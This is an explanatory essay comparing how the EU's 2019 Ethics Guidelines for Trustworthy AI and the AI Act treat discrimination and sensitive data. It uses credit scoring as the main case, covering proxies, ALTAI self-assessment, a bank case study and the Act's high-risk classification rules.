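# Discrimination and Sensitive Data in the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and the AI Act, with Credit Scoring as the Main Case

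## The two texts, their history and the terms they use

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (the 2019 Guidelines) and the AI Act are two European Union texts on artificial intelligence. The Guidelines are advice that a group of experts wrote for the European Commission, and no authority can fine anyone for ignoring them. The AI Act is a law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Much of the writing about it dates from when it was a draft and calls it the "proposed" AI Act, which is now misleading. The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, and the EU has amended it once, in July 2026.

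Both texts address, among many other subjects, the risk that an AI system will treat some groups of people worse than others. Lending is a natural place to study that risk because banks have used statistical scores for decades to decide who gets a loan. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also lists credit scoring that prevents people from getting a loan among the "high-risk" uses of AI, which the Act allows only under strict duties.

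### Who wrote them, and when

In 2018 the Commission, the EU's executive, set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI to advise on its AI strategy. The Guidelines were the group's first product. The group alone was responsible for their contents, which should not be taken as an official position of the Commission, according to a notice in the group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* (2018). Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) report in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that members soon described the group dropping the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its policy recommendations under pressure from industry.

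A law needs more institutions. As Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain, only the Commission can propose EU legislation. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then amend the draft and adopt it, partly in formal votes and partly in closed negotiations. The main dates for the two texts are these:

- December 2018: the expert group publishes draft Guidelines and receives more than 500 comments.
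- 8 April 2019: the group presents the final Guidelines, whose seven requirements the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises.
- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposes an AI regulation (the 2021 proposal).
- 13 June 2024: Parliament and Council sign the AI Act, six months after reaching a political agreement. European Sources Online dates its publication to 12 July.
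- 19 November 2025: the Commission proposes to amend the Act.
- 8 July 2026: Parliament and Council sign the amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which enter into force on 27 July.

The AI Act's text changed a good deal between 2021 and 2024. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) reports that the Commission's original drafts had no explicit provisions on the rights of individuals, and that members of the Parliament did not at first give priority to algorithmic discrimination. Negotiators later added wording on fairness. An accurate account of the 2021 proposal may therefore not apply to the final law.

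The AI Act kept the proposal's product-safety framework. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 EU decision on the marketing of products, and Meding notes that the same legislative framework covers medical devices and children's toys. The Act therefore uses some terms that are odd for a bank. A firm "places on the market" a credit score, and the national enforcer is a "market surveillance authority".

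In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the legislators say that late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory structures made the burden on firms heavier than expected. They therefore postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The regulation is easily confused with another proposal, because the Commission's package of November 2025 contained two with similar names. As Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus Package Series* explains, the "Digital Omnibus on AI" concerned the AI Act, while a separate "Digital Omnibus" concerned other laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

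### A credit score and the two firms behind it

A credit score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. To produce one, a firm starts with records of past loans. Each record must include the facts the lender had when the borrower applied, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and whether the borrower went on to repay or default (say, by falling three months behind). The firm then uses a statistical procedure to find the weights on those facts that best separate the borrowers who defaulted from those who did not. In the AI Act, such records are called "training data", and this step is called "fitting" the system's parameters.

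A very small model, with invented numbers, might look like this:

$$z = -2.0 + 0.9 \times (\text{missed payments}) - 0.1 \times (\text{years in current job})$$

The estimated probability of default is then $1/(1+e^{-z})$. For an applicant with five years in the job and no missed payments, $z$ is −2.5 and the probability is about 8%. For a second applicant who differs only in having missed one payment, $z$ is −1.6 and the probability is about 17%. If the lender refuses everyone above 10%, the first applicant gets the loan and the second does not. Real scores work on the same principle, but they use more inputs and usually convert the probability into points.

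People choose which facts to collect, what counts as a default and where to put the cut-off. But the weights are calculated from the data, and reflect only what went together with default in the past, whatever the reason. The data are also incomplete, because nobody knows whether the applicants whom lenders turned away would have repaid.

Suppose a scoring company builds such a model and sells the scores under its own brand, and a bank buys them to decide which applicants to accept. The AI Act puts different duties on the two firms. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the scoring company is the provider because it develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in its professional work. The applicant, who has the most to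 lose from a bad score, is neither. A bank is both provider and deployer if it builds a model for its own use, or has a contractor build one, and runs it under its own name.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The EU's ban on discrimination is older than the AI Act and sits mainly in four directives. A regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state, whereas each state has to write a directive into its own law. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) add in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that the equality directives set only minimum standards, so a state may go further. A bank that lends in two member states is therefore subject to the same AI Act in both, but also to each state's own equality law.

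These laws forbid unequal treatment on a fixed list of grounds, such as sex or ethnic origin, called protected characteristics. They forbid it in two forms, and the definitions in the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually known as the Race Equality Directive, serve as the model for both. The directive covers services available to the public, including bank loans.

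Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another real or hypothetical person in a comparable situation. It is direct discrimination, for example, if a credit score deducts points from one applicant for being Roma but not from another with the same income, debts and payment history.

Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts people of a particular origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Suppose that the score contains nothing about origin but deducts points for living in certain postcodes, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. The postcode is then a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected characteristic, and the bank will refuse members of the minority more often. Whether the bank has broken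 the law depends on its justification. Avoiding unpaid loans is surely a legitimate aim, but necessity would be harder to show. If the applicant's own payment record predicts default just as well, it is difficult to see why the bank needs the postcode.

The Court of Justice of the EU developed the idea in *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, a case about an employer that had opened its pension scheme only to full-time staff. The rule did not mention sex, but it would have a discriminatory effect if far more women than men worked part-time, and the Court held that the employer would then have to justify it. In a later case, *Kalliri*, the Court applied the same reasoning to a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits, which excluded most women.

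Weerts and colleagues explain that the law allows only a short list of exceptions for direct discrimination, while a defendant can justify indirect discrimination much more widely. A lender accused of deducting points for Roma origin therefore cannot simply reply that the deduction made its forecasts more accurate. Discrimination can still be direct when the model leaves out the protected characteristic, because the Court treats some proxies as "inseparably linked" to one. The standard example is pregnancy, which is linked to sex. A decision based on such a proxy counts as direct discrimination.

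Neither form requires an intention to discriminate. In American law, the nearest equivalent of direct discrimination, "disparate treatment", does require it. Weerts and colleagues write that direct discrimination in EU law needs no moral wrongdoing, and Meding makes the same point in discussing the AI Act. The difference is large for statistical models. The scoring company may have included ethnic origin among its inputs purely to improve its predictions, and the fitting procedure may have attached a penalty to it without anyone deciding that it should. An applicant who loses a loan that way has still suffered direct discrimination, and does not have to show that any employee was prejudiced.

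### Protected characteristics and sensitive data

Besides equality law, which governs how a lender treats people, data protection law governs what the lender may know about them. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits, with exceptions, the processing of "special categories" of personal data, commonly called *sensitive data*. These are data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, health, and sex life or sexual orientation, together with genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) describes this list and the list of characteristics protected by equality law as similar but not identical.

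| Characteristic | Protected by EU equality directives? | Special category under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Often, because information about a disability is often health data |
| Sex | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes | No |

All six characteristics with a "yes" in the middle column are protected in employment, but in access to goods and services, according to Weerts and colleagues, the EU directives protect only racial or ethnic origin and sex.

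Because of this mismatch, a bank can normally check whether its score discriminates by sex, but usually not whether it discriminates by ethnic origin, the other ground that the directives protect in lending. The obvious check is to compare refusals between groups. The sex of applicants is ordinary personal data that the bank may well have on file, but the GDPR generally forbids it to collect data on ethnic origin. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) describes this as a dilemma within the law: developers should audit their systems for discrimination involving the same categories of data that the law generally prohibits them from collecting. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that many technical methods against discrimination assume that an organisation holds the data. Article 4a of the AI Act now contains a narrow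 permission for this purpose.

The prohibition was partly a measure against discrimination. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), a Dutch article on the tension between non-discrimination law and data protection law, quotes a Council of Europe resolution from the early 1970s under which organisations should not, in general, record information that might lead to unfair discrimination. A clerk with a card index who does not know an applicant's religion will find it hard to discriminate on that basis, but leaving the information out works less well against a model that can infer it from other inputs.

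### Opaque models

The small formula above shows how each input affects the result. A missed payment adds 0.9 to $z$ for every applicant, and ethnic origin adds nothing because the formula has no term for it. Many newer models cannot be read this way. One common type consists of hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the application (more than two missed payments? less than three years in the job?) and raises or lowers the estimate slightly depending on the results. The effect of a missed payment then depends on the rest of the application. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of intermediate numbers, most of which have no assigned meaning.

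Such a model is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow the path from inputs to output by reading it, even when nothing is hidden. An engineer with the complete file can rerun every step and get the same score, yet still be unable to give the applicant a reason that a person could check. Secrecy is a different obstacle. If the scoring company keeps its formula as a trade secret, the bank may be unable to read even a simple one. Disclosure would solve that problem, but it does little to make a model with hundreds of decision trees understandable.

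The European Commission gives opacity as one of its reasons for having an AI law, because it is difficult to assess whether a system has unfairly disadvantaged someone if nobody can find out why it reached its decision. Proxies make this harder. An inspector who searches an opaque model for ethnic origin may find no trace of it, even though the postcode, the type of employment and a dozen spending habits together act as a substitute for it. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* reports that researchers have repeatedly shown that biases connected to special categories can appear in trained systems even when the data contained none of those categories.

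A tester can still examine an opaque model from the outside by feeding it applications and comparing the scores. Meding notes that some kinds of fairness analysis need only this "black box" access. But the comparison works only if the tester knows which group each applicant belongs to, and banks usually do not have this information for ethnic origin.

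## What the 2019 Guidelines ask for on non-discrimination

The expert group's Guidelines move from general aims to practical questions. The overall aim is "trustworthy AI", which means that a system should be lawful, ethical and robust. Robust here means reliable both technically and in the social setting where people use the system. The group gives advice only on the ethical and robust components and assumes that organisations obey the law. A bank could therefore follow all of the Guidelines without showing that it complies with the Race Equality Directive. The assessment list at the end of the document includes a notice, which Ethics Guides reproduces, that compliance with the list is not evidence of legal compliance.

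Below the components, the Guidelines set out four principles, which the group drew from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and from international human rights law. They are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out what a system does and why). Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group's work at the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) how the group derived seven more concrete requirements from these principles and then turned them into questions for practitioners. The European Commission lists the first four requirements as human oversight, technical robustness, sound handling of privacy and data, and transparency. The fifth is diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, the sixth is the well-being of society and the environment, and the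 seventh is accountability.

The Guidelines acknowledge that people interpret fairness in many ways, and describe it as having a substantive and a procedural side. The substantive side is a just distribution of benefits and costs, and freedom from unfair bias, discrimination and stigmatisation. The procedural side is a person's ability to contest a decision and obtain redress, which requires that whoever is responsible for the decision be identifiable and that the process behind it be explicable.

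A lender can meet the substantive side of fairness and fail the procedural side, or the reverse. It might refuse minority applicants no more often than other applicants, yet give nobody a way to correct a payment wrongly recorded as missed. Or it might handle appeals well but use a score that deducts points for certain postcodes, in which case an appeal would not help the applicants affected, because their postcodes are recorded correctly.

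The substantive side of fairness also leaves a choice open. In the glossary of the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment*, fairness is an ideal of equal treatment "between individuals or between groups of individuals", but the Expert Group does not say which should take priority when the two conflict. For example, a bank that refuses everyone whose estimated probability of default is above 10% treats individuals alike in one sense, but may refuse one group twice as often as another.

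### The fifth requirement

The requirement on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness has three parts: avoidance of unfair bias, accessibility and universal design, and stakeholder participation.

The group warns that data sets may contain historic bias, be incomplete or come from badly managed collections. A system that carries these faults forward can discriminate, directly or indirectly, without anyone intending it. Bias can also enter through the way people design the system. To address this, the group recommends oversight processes that examine the system's purpose, constraints and decisions, and it encourages organisations to hire people from diverse backgrounds. The same section of the Guidelines covers firms that exploit consumers' biases or collude on prices, so its notion of bias is broader than equality law's notion of discrimination.

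The Guidelines' most specific advice is that organisations should remove "identifiable and discriminatory bias" when they collect data, "where possible". In credit scoring, it often isn't possible. Suppose a bank's branch managers spent years accepting Roma applicants only if they earned far more than the usual minimum. The bank's records now contain almost no Roma borrowers on ordinary incomes, and a model trained on those records can learn little about how such borrowers repay. The bank can't fix this when it collects the data, because it never made the missing loans. It could lend to a sample of people it would normally refuse and see whether they repay, or buy records from other lenders, but the first option costs money and the other lenders' records may have the same gap.

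Some faults are easier to fix at this stage. If one branch counted a default after two missed monthly payments and another after three, the bank can settle on a single definition. But the word "identifiable" is a further limit, since the bank can notice a shortage of Roma borrowers only if it knows who is Roma. In its own summary, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the European Commission set a more workable deadline, asking organisations to address such biases before they train a system on the data.

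Accessibility means that people can use a product regardless of age, gender or ability, with particular attention to disability. Universal design means planning for the widest range of users from the start. For a lender, both cover exclusion that no analysis of scores would reveal. If a blind applicant's screen reader cannot handle the online form, the applicant gives up before the model produces a score and never appears among the refusals.

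Stakeholder participation means consulting the people a system may affect, both during its design and after its launch. The group's questions cover users and also "subjects", the people the system is used on. In the running example, the users are the bank's loan officers and the subjects are the applicants. The bank could easily consult only the officers.

The Guidelines cover sensitive data under a separate requirement, privacy. The group warns there that records of a person's behaviour may allow a system to infer the person's sexual orientation, age, gender, or religious or political views, which is also how proxies for these traits arise. It adds that organisations must not use data about people to discriminate against them unlawfully or unfairly. But the Guidelines contain no rule on whether a bank may collect ethnic origin to find out whether its score discriminates. The High-Level Expert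 Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) included this conflict in its guidance on tensions between objectives, with the example that "identifying and correcting bias might contrast with privacy protections". The matching passage of the final text keeps the general advice about tensions but drops the example.

### Opaque models and trade-offs

The 2019 Guidelines concede that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, or which combination of inputs led to it. They call such cases "black box" algorithms and recommend other measures for them, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. Traceability means keeping records of the data, how people labelled them, the algorithm and the decisions. Auditability means that assessors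 can examine the algorithms, data and design process. How much explanation a system needs depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

For the credit score made of several hundred decision trees, good records would show which loan files the scoring company used, which version of the model scored which applicant, and on what inputs. To find out whether a mixture of spending habits had served as a proxy for ethnic origin, an auditor would still have to compare results between groups. The Commission's 2019 communication also links opacity to testing: the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. But a bank usually lacks the data to run such tests for ethnic origin.

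Under the Guidelines, an organisation facing conflicting requirements should identify the interests and values at stake, acknowledge the conflict openly, and assess each possible trade-off by its risk to ethical principles, including fundamental rights. It should document its reasons, and the person who decides should be accountable for the choice and keep reviewing it. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the organisation should not go ahead with the system in that form.

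The instruction not to proceed is among the firmest in the Guidelines. Under it, a scoring company that could meet its accuracy target only with a model that nobody could test for ethnic bias would have to consider whether to sell the model at all. The weakness of this instruction is that the company makes that decision itself. The 2020 revision of the assessment list repeats the Guidelines' passage on trade-offs almost word for word but omits the instruction not to proceed.

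### The bias questions, put to a lender

More than 350 organisations tested a pilot version of the group's assessment list between 26 June and 1 December 2019. According to DataEthics' *New assessment list for trustworthy AI*, the feedback came from fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies, two public questionnaires (one for technical and one for non-technical respondents) and an open channel for good practices. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* reports that respondents wanted improvements to the list's feasibility, content, structure, and relation to existing rules and best practices. The group then shortened the list, cut adjectives open to interpretation, and separated legal obligations more clearly from recommendations. It presented the result, known as ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. The European Commission's *Assessment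 List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) describes it as a checklist for developers and deployers.

ALTAI is for systems that an organisation develops, deploys, buys or uses, so both the scoring company and the bank could fill it in. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends a mixed team that includes data scientists, procurement officers, front-end staff, lawyers and managers. Most of the questions are yes-or-no, and a bare "yes" proves little. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) gets closer to usable evidence by turning the fifth requirement into ten technical and organisational measures, such as auditing data for underrepresented cases and monitoring fairness indicators over time. The table pairs shortened questions from the ALTAI chapter *Requirement #5 Diversity, Non-discrimination and Fairness* with evidence that a lender might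 reasonably offer.

| Question | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|
| Did you consider whether the data represent the people affected? | Past borrowers by sex, age and region, set against the people who now apply; a list of groups with too few records to judge |
| Did you test for specific groups or problematic uses? | Refusal and default rates for each group, with separate results for people with short credit histories |
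| Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing yours? | A dated paper with the definition, the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them |
| Did you consult the affected communities about the definition? | Minutes of meetings, for example with organisations of older or disabled people, and a note of what changed afterwards |
| Did you use metrics to test the definition? | A figure calculated on a named data set, and the value at which the lender would act |
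| Can people flag bias or poor performance? | A named contact, a log of complaints and a record of the response to each |
| Do you test and monitor for bias throughout the system's life? | The same figures, recalculated at fixed intervals after launch |

Some of this evidence is easy to produce for the score that deducts points for postcodes. The scoring company can run a sensitivity analysis by scoring the same application twice, changing only the postcode, and checking whether the applicant falls below the cut-off. This requires no sensitive data, but it measures only the effect of the postcode, not who suffers from it. The bank can probably fill in the second row of the table for refusal rates by sex, but it will usually have to leave the row blank for ethnic origin. ALTAI sets no consequence for leaving it blank.

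*Applying the ALTAI framework to a credit scoring algorithm for mortgages*, by Barrué, Cortés and colleagues, describes a similar exercise at De Volksbank, a state-owned Dutch bank with 3.2 million customers. The bank's model estimates the probability of default from inputs such as previous arrears, expenses relative to income, and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. A loan officer sees the result as a red, amber or green light and makes the final decision, which may go against the light. The bank did not want loan officers to know exactly how the inputs affect the result, because it feared they would game the model.

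The interviewees knew about algorithmic unfairness and agreed that De Volksbank should avoid it. But the bank had no settled definition of fairness, and although it reported in detail on how well the model separated good debtors from bad ones, it had no fairness metric. Staff had reported algorithmic bias twice. Each time the bank left the algorithm as it was and issued guidelines to the people using it, and neither report led its oversight departments to search systematically for other cases. The bank could have produced something for the table's row on flagging bias, but very little for the rows on definitions and metrics.

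The bankers interviewed also misunderstood some of the researchers' terms. They took "risk" to mean credit risk, and "discrimination" to mean the model's ability to tell good debtors from bad, which is what a credit score is for. Someone filling in the form alone could easily have answered a question about prejudice by reporting how accurate the model was. The French financial supervisor ACPR (2026) has since tried to clear up part of this confusion by separating disparity, bias and discrimination as three levels of analysis.

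Barrué and colleagues conclude that ALTAI is of limited use as an independent self-assessment, and more useful as material for an interviewer who can rephrase the questions and press for an answer. This is one case study at one bank, but it concerns the kind of system discussed here. The problem they describe, that the questions are closed and worded very generally, also seems to remain after the revision that followed the piloting.

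### Ethics washing or groundwork for a law

The Guidelines are not binding, and they name no authority to check the answers. The group that wrote them no longer exists. In the 2018 draft, the experts promised a way for organisations to sign up formally. But when ALTAI appeared, Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) noted that companies still had no formal way to signal that they adhered to the list.

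The Guidelines also do not set a metric for fairness. *Standardizing fairness evaluation procedures* describes the consequence for small personal loans, where auditors struggle to reach a consistent judgement because there are many fairness indicators and no agreed criteria for choosing among them in a given field. Two lenders could buy the same score, use different definitions of fairness, and both truthfully answer that they had measured fairness.

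Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the group, criticised the Guidelines as soon as they came out. In an April 2019 newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". By ethics washing he meant companies cultivating ethical debates to distract the public and delay effective regulation. He complained that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists, and that the group had dropped "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should ban, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. The final text treats these as "critical concerns". Metzinger still thought the document was the best of its kind in the world.

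DIGITALEUROPE's *High-Level Expert Group unveils new tool for responsible AI* (2020) describes the trade association as a key member of the group and "instrumental" in developing ALTAI. This does not prove that industry weakened the text. Smuha argues that putting principles into practice requires engineers and the companies that build and use the systems, as well as ethicists, lawyers and civil society.

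Her account also contains a reply to the wider charge. The experts knew that a voluntary code might become an "empty PR-exercise", and they wrote the assessment list to prevent that. The Guidelines were also only half of their task. The other half was recommendations to EU institutions and member states, including advice on regulation. On this view, the Guidelines were for practitioners, in addition to their legal duties, while the recommendations addressed the question of new law to lawmakers. The 2018 draft supports her, since the experts wrote there that they did not intend the Guidelines to replace or deter regulation.

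Later events also mostly support her. In April 2019 the Commission called the Guidelines "valuable input for its policy-making". Ten months later, in the European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), it used the piloting to look for gaps in the law. It reported that existing rules already reflected several of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors they did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. In July 2020, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Commission welcomes final Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* carried a statement by the responsible commissioner, Thierry Breton, that the experts' input would feed into the coming legal framework. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Article 5 of the Act prohibits social scoring, which makes one of Metzinger's red lines binding law.

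So the Guidelines did not take the place of a law. Metzinger's complaint about time is harder to dismiss. The high-risk duties for credit scoring will apply from December 2027, more than eight years after the group presented the Guidelines, and until then no one can force a lender to follow their advice on bias. But most of that delay came from the legislative process and late technical standards, so it is hard to blame on a debate about ethics.

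### What the AI Act took over

Much of the Guidelines' content is now in the AI Act, though unevenly. The table gives the main counterparts for a high-risk system.

| Requirement in the Guidelines | Main counterpart in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14, on human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, on data governance; privacy remains mainly a matter for the GDPR |
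| Transparency | Article 12, on automatic logs; Article 13, on information for deployers; Article 86, on explaining individual decisions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No article of its own; bias checks in Article 10 and accessibility in Article 16 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mainly the voluntary codes of conduct in Article 95 |
| Accountability | Articles 9, 11 and 17, on risk management, documentation and quality management |

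The AI Act has an article for each of the three gaps from the White Paper: Article 12 for traceability, Article 13 for transparency and Article 14 for human oversight. It makes only part of the fifth requirement binding. A provider of a credit score must examine its data for bias, but stakeholder participation, which the Guidelines treat as an equal part of the requirement, is only one of the aims that firms may adopt in a voluntary code. This is probably because the EU already had equality directives and the Commission was looking for gaps in existing law.

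The legislators name the Guidelines in recital 27 of the AI Act, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duties itself. They describe the seven requirements as non-binding principles that developers should, when possible, apply to the design and use of AI models, and that should serve as a basis for codes of conduct. They also encourage industry, researchers, civil society and standards bodies to take the principles into account in voluntary best practices and standards.

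Recital 27 of the AI Act summarises the fifth requirement more narrowly than the Guidelines state it. Under the recital, developers should avoid discriminatory impacts and unfair biases "that are prohibited by Union or national law", whereas the Guidelines offered ethical advice that went beyond the law. For example, a credit score might mark down applicants over 65 more than their repayment records warrant. A reader could call this unfair bias under the Guidelines, but under recital 27 would first have to find a law against it. The EU directives do not protect age in access to loans, so the answer depends on the member state.

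According to ACPR, the Act's binding fairness requirements apply only to high-risk systems, while for all other AI it reaffirms a principle of non-discrimination. The supervisor also notes that older financial rules often protect customers by having the bank refrain from lending or selling to them, whereas the AI Act focuses more on the people this excludes.

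## Deciding whether a credit-scoring system is high-risk

A lender's obligations under the AI Act depend on whether its credit-scoring system is high-risk. The provider assesses this before it sells the system or starts to use it, and the market surveillance authority can later overrule the assessment. A credit-scoring system is high-risk if it is an AI system, its provider intends it for one of the uses in Annex III of the Act, and no exception applies.

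The most detailed guidance on these tests is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published it on 19 May, after missing the 2 February deadline in Article 6(5) of the Act. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the consultation on the draft closed on 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have published one by early December. The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But supervisors will probably start from the draft, so a lender that departs from it should keep its reasons on file.

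### Whether a logistic regression is an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The system may adapt after launch but does not have to. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. If a committee of loan officers decides to deduct ten points for each missed payment, the scorecard is not an AI system, even if a computer adds up the points.

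The small formula for $z$ shown earlier is a harder case. It is a logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, and its weights come from past loans rather than a committee. The 2021 proposal covered it, because its list of AI techniques included "statistical approaches". The final Act has no such list. In separate guidelines on the definition, first published in February 2025, the Commission excluded systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, and named linear and logistic regression among those methods.

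That passage seems to concern cases such as a model that approximates a slow weather calculation, although a lender could read it as exempting ordinary scorecards. Fitting a formula to predict which applicants will default is different, and the Act's definition of training data describes it well. A penalty on certain postcodes also does the same harm in a regression as in a neural network. The argument for an exemption is that it would spare the models that inspectors can read most easily and give lenders a reason to keep using them. In its 2026 draft, the European Commission refers readers back to the earlier guidelines without settling the question, so a bank that treats its regression as exempt is taking a real risk.

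### Point 5(b) and its history

Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI systems used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except systems used to detect financial fraud. The legislators included these systems because they determine people's access to money and to services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications, and may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination or create new ones (recital 58).

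The 2021 proposal had the same core rule and nearly the same reason for it, but a different exception. It exempted systems that small-scale providers (firms with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets) put into service for their own use. The Commission argued that such systems had little impact and that alternatives were available on the market. The proposal would have exempted an online lender with 30 employees and a model it built itself, but the final Act covers it. A refusal harms the applicant equally whatever the lender's size, so the final rule is probably better. The 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council do give small firms some relief by letting them submit their technical documentation on a simplified form.

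Whether a credit-scoring system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which authorities look for in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the provider's brochure shows a bank using the product to screen borrowers, a line in the terms of service that rules out lending will not help the provider. The European Commission holds that human involvement, such as a person taking the final decision at De Volksbank, has no effect on whether a use falls under Annex III. It also counts a label, such as that bank's traffic light, as a credit score, just like a number or a ranking.

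The draft also limits point 5(b) to essential services. The word "essential" appears in the heading above the point, not in the point itself, but the Commission reads the heading into it. The draft treats ordinary loans, mortgages, credit-card limits and overdrafts as essential, but not premium credit cards, credit for trading in securities or "special loans, such as leisure/travel loans". A provider that relies on this limit must show that its system is solely for non-essential services. This will be difficult for most lenders, because a general personal loan can pay for a holiday or a new boiler, and the same model usually scores both applicants.

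### Fraud, capital, company loans and prices

Fraud detection is the only exception in the text of point 5(b). Under the draft, it must be the system's main purpose, as with a tool that looks for forged payslips or altered identity cards. The tool's result may feed into the credit score without making the tool high-risk. The exception does not cover money-laundering checks, but these stay outside point 5(b) as long as they do not also assess creditworthiness.

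An applicant can lose a loan through a false fraud alert as easily as through a low score, and a fraud filter may raise false alerts more often for one ethnic group than for another. The AI Act's exception for fraud detection removes the high-risk duties in that case, but the Race Equality Directive still applies.

Banks also estimate default risk to calculate how much capital EU law requires them to hold against possible losses. Some are allowed to use their own models for this, under what regulators call the internal ratings-based approach. Recital 58 describes such models as not high-risk. But the capital rules also contain a "use test", which requires a bank's internal ratings to play an essential role in its credit approvals, so banks often use one model for both purposes. The European Commission treats such a dual-use model as high-risk, whichever purpose is the main one. If a bank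 runs two separate systems, only the one that scores applicants is high-risk, even if that system uses the capital model's output.

That last point is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, where the Commission says it will assess linked systems as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A capital model that supplies the main input to a credit score seems to meet that condition. The draft leaves whether linked systems count as one or two to case-by-case assessment, so a bank that relies on the separation should be able to document it.

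Loans to companies are outside point 5(b), because a company is not a natural person. The draft also excludes the assessment of an owner whose personal finances back a company loan, on the ground that the company is the main beneficiary. A system that scores sole traders on business data alone is outside too, even though sole traders are natural persons. These exclusions are open to challenge. For example, a lender that refuses a small shop owner because of their personal credit history has evaluated that person's creditworthiness in the ordinary sense of the words.

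A system that only sets interest rates is not high-risk, even if it relies on a credit score, but one that assesses applicants and prices their loans in a single process is. A lender whose credit-scoring system is subject to the high-risk rules could therefore still charge one group more through a separate pricing model that those rules do not cover. By contrast, the next point in Annex III expressly covers pricing for life and health insurance.

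The draft also leaves out systems for valuing collateral, monitoring existing loans, handling complaints and helping people fill in the application form. This help may include telling applicants how an answer would change their chance of approval, which could discourage some from applying.

### Why profiling closes the exemption in Article 6(3)

The 2021 proposal made every system within Annex III high-risk. During the negotiations, the legislators added Article 6(3), under which a provider may exempt a system that does not materially influence decisions. The system must do one of four things:

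- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a finished human activity;
- detect patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that comes later.

The exemptions in Article 6(3) don't apply to credit scoring, because the same article says that a system within Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles natural persons. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation or reliability. A credit-scoring system that uses someone's payment record to estimate whether they will repay meets every part of this definition.

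Even without the profiling rule, most credit-scoring systems would meet none of the four conditions for an exemption. The European Commission notes that a system does more than a narrow procedural task if it attaches a score or ranking to its input, and does more than prepare for a decision if it evaluates a particular case. The profiling rule makes these questions unnecessary. Under it, a scoring company cannot avoid the high-risk classification by claiming, for example, that its score is only one of several things a loan officer considers.

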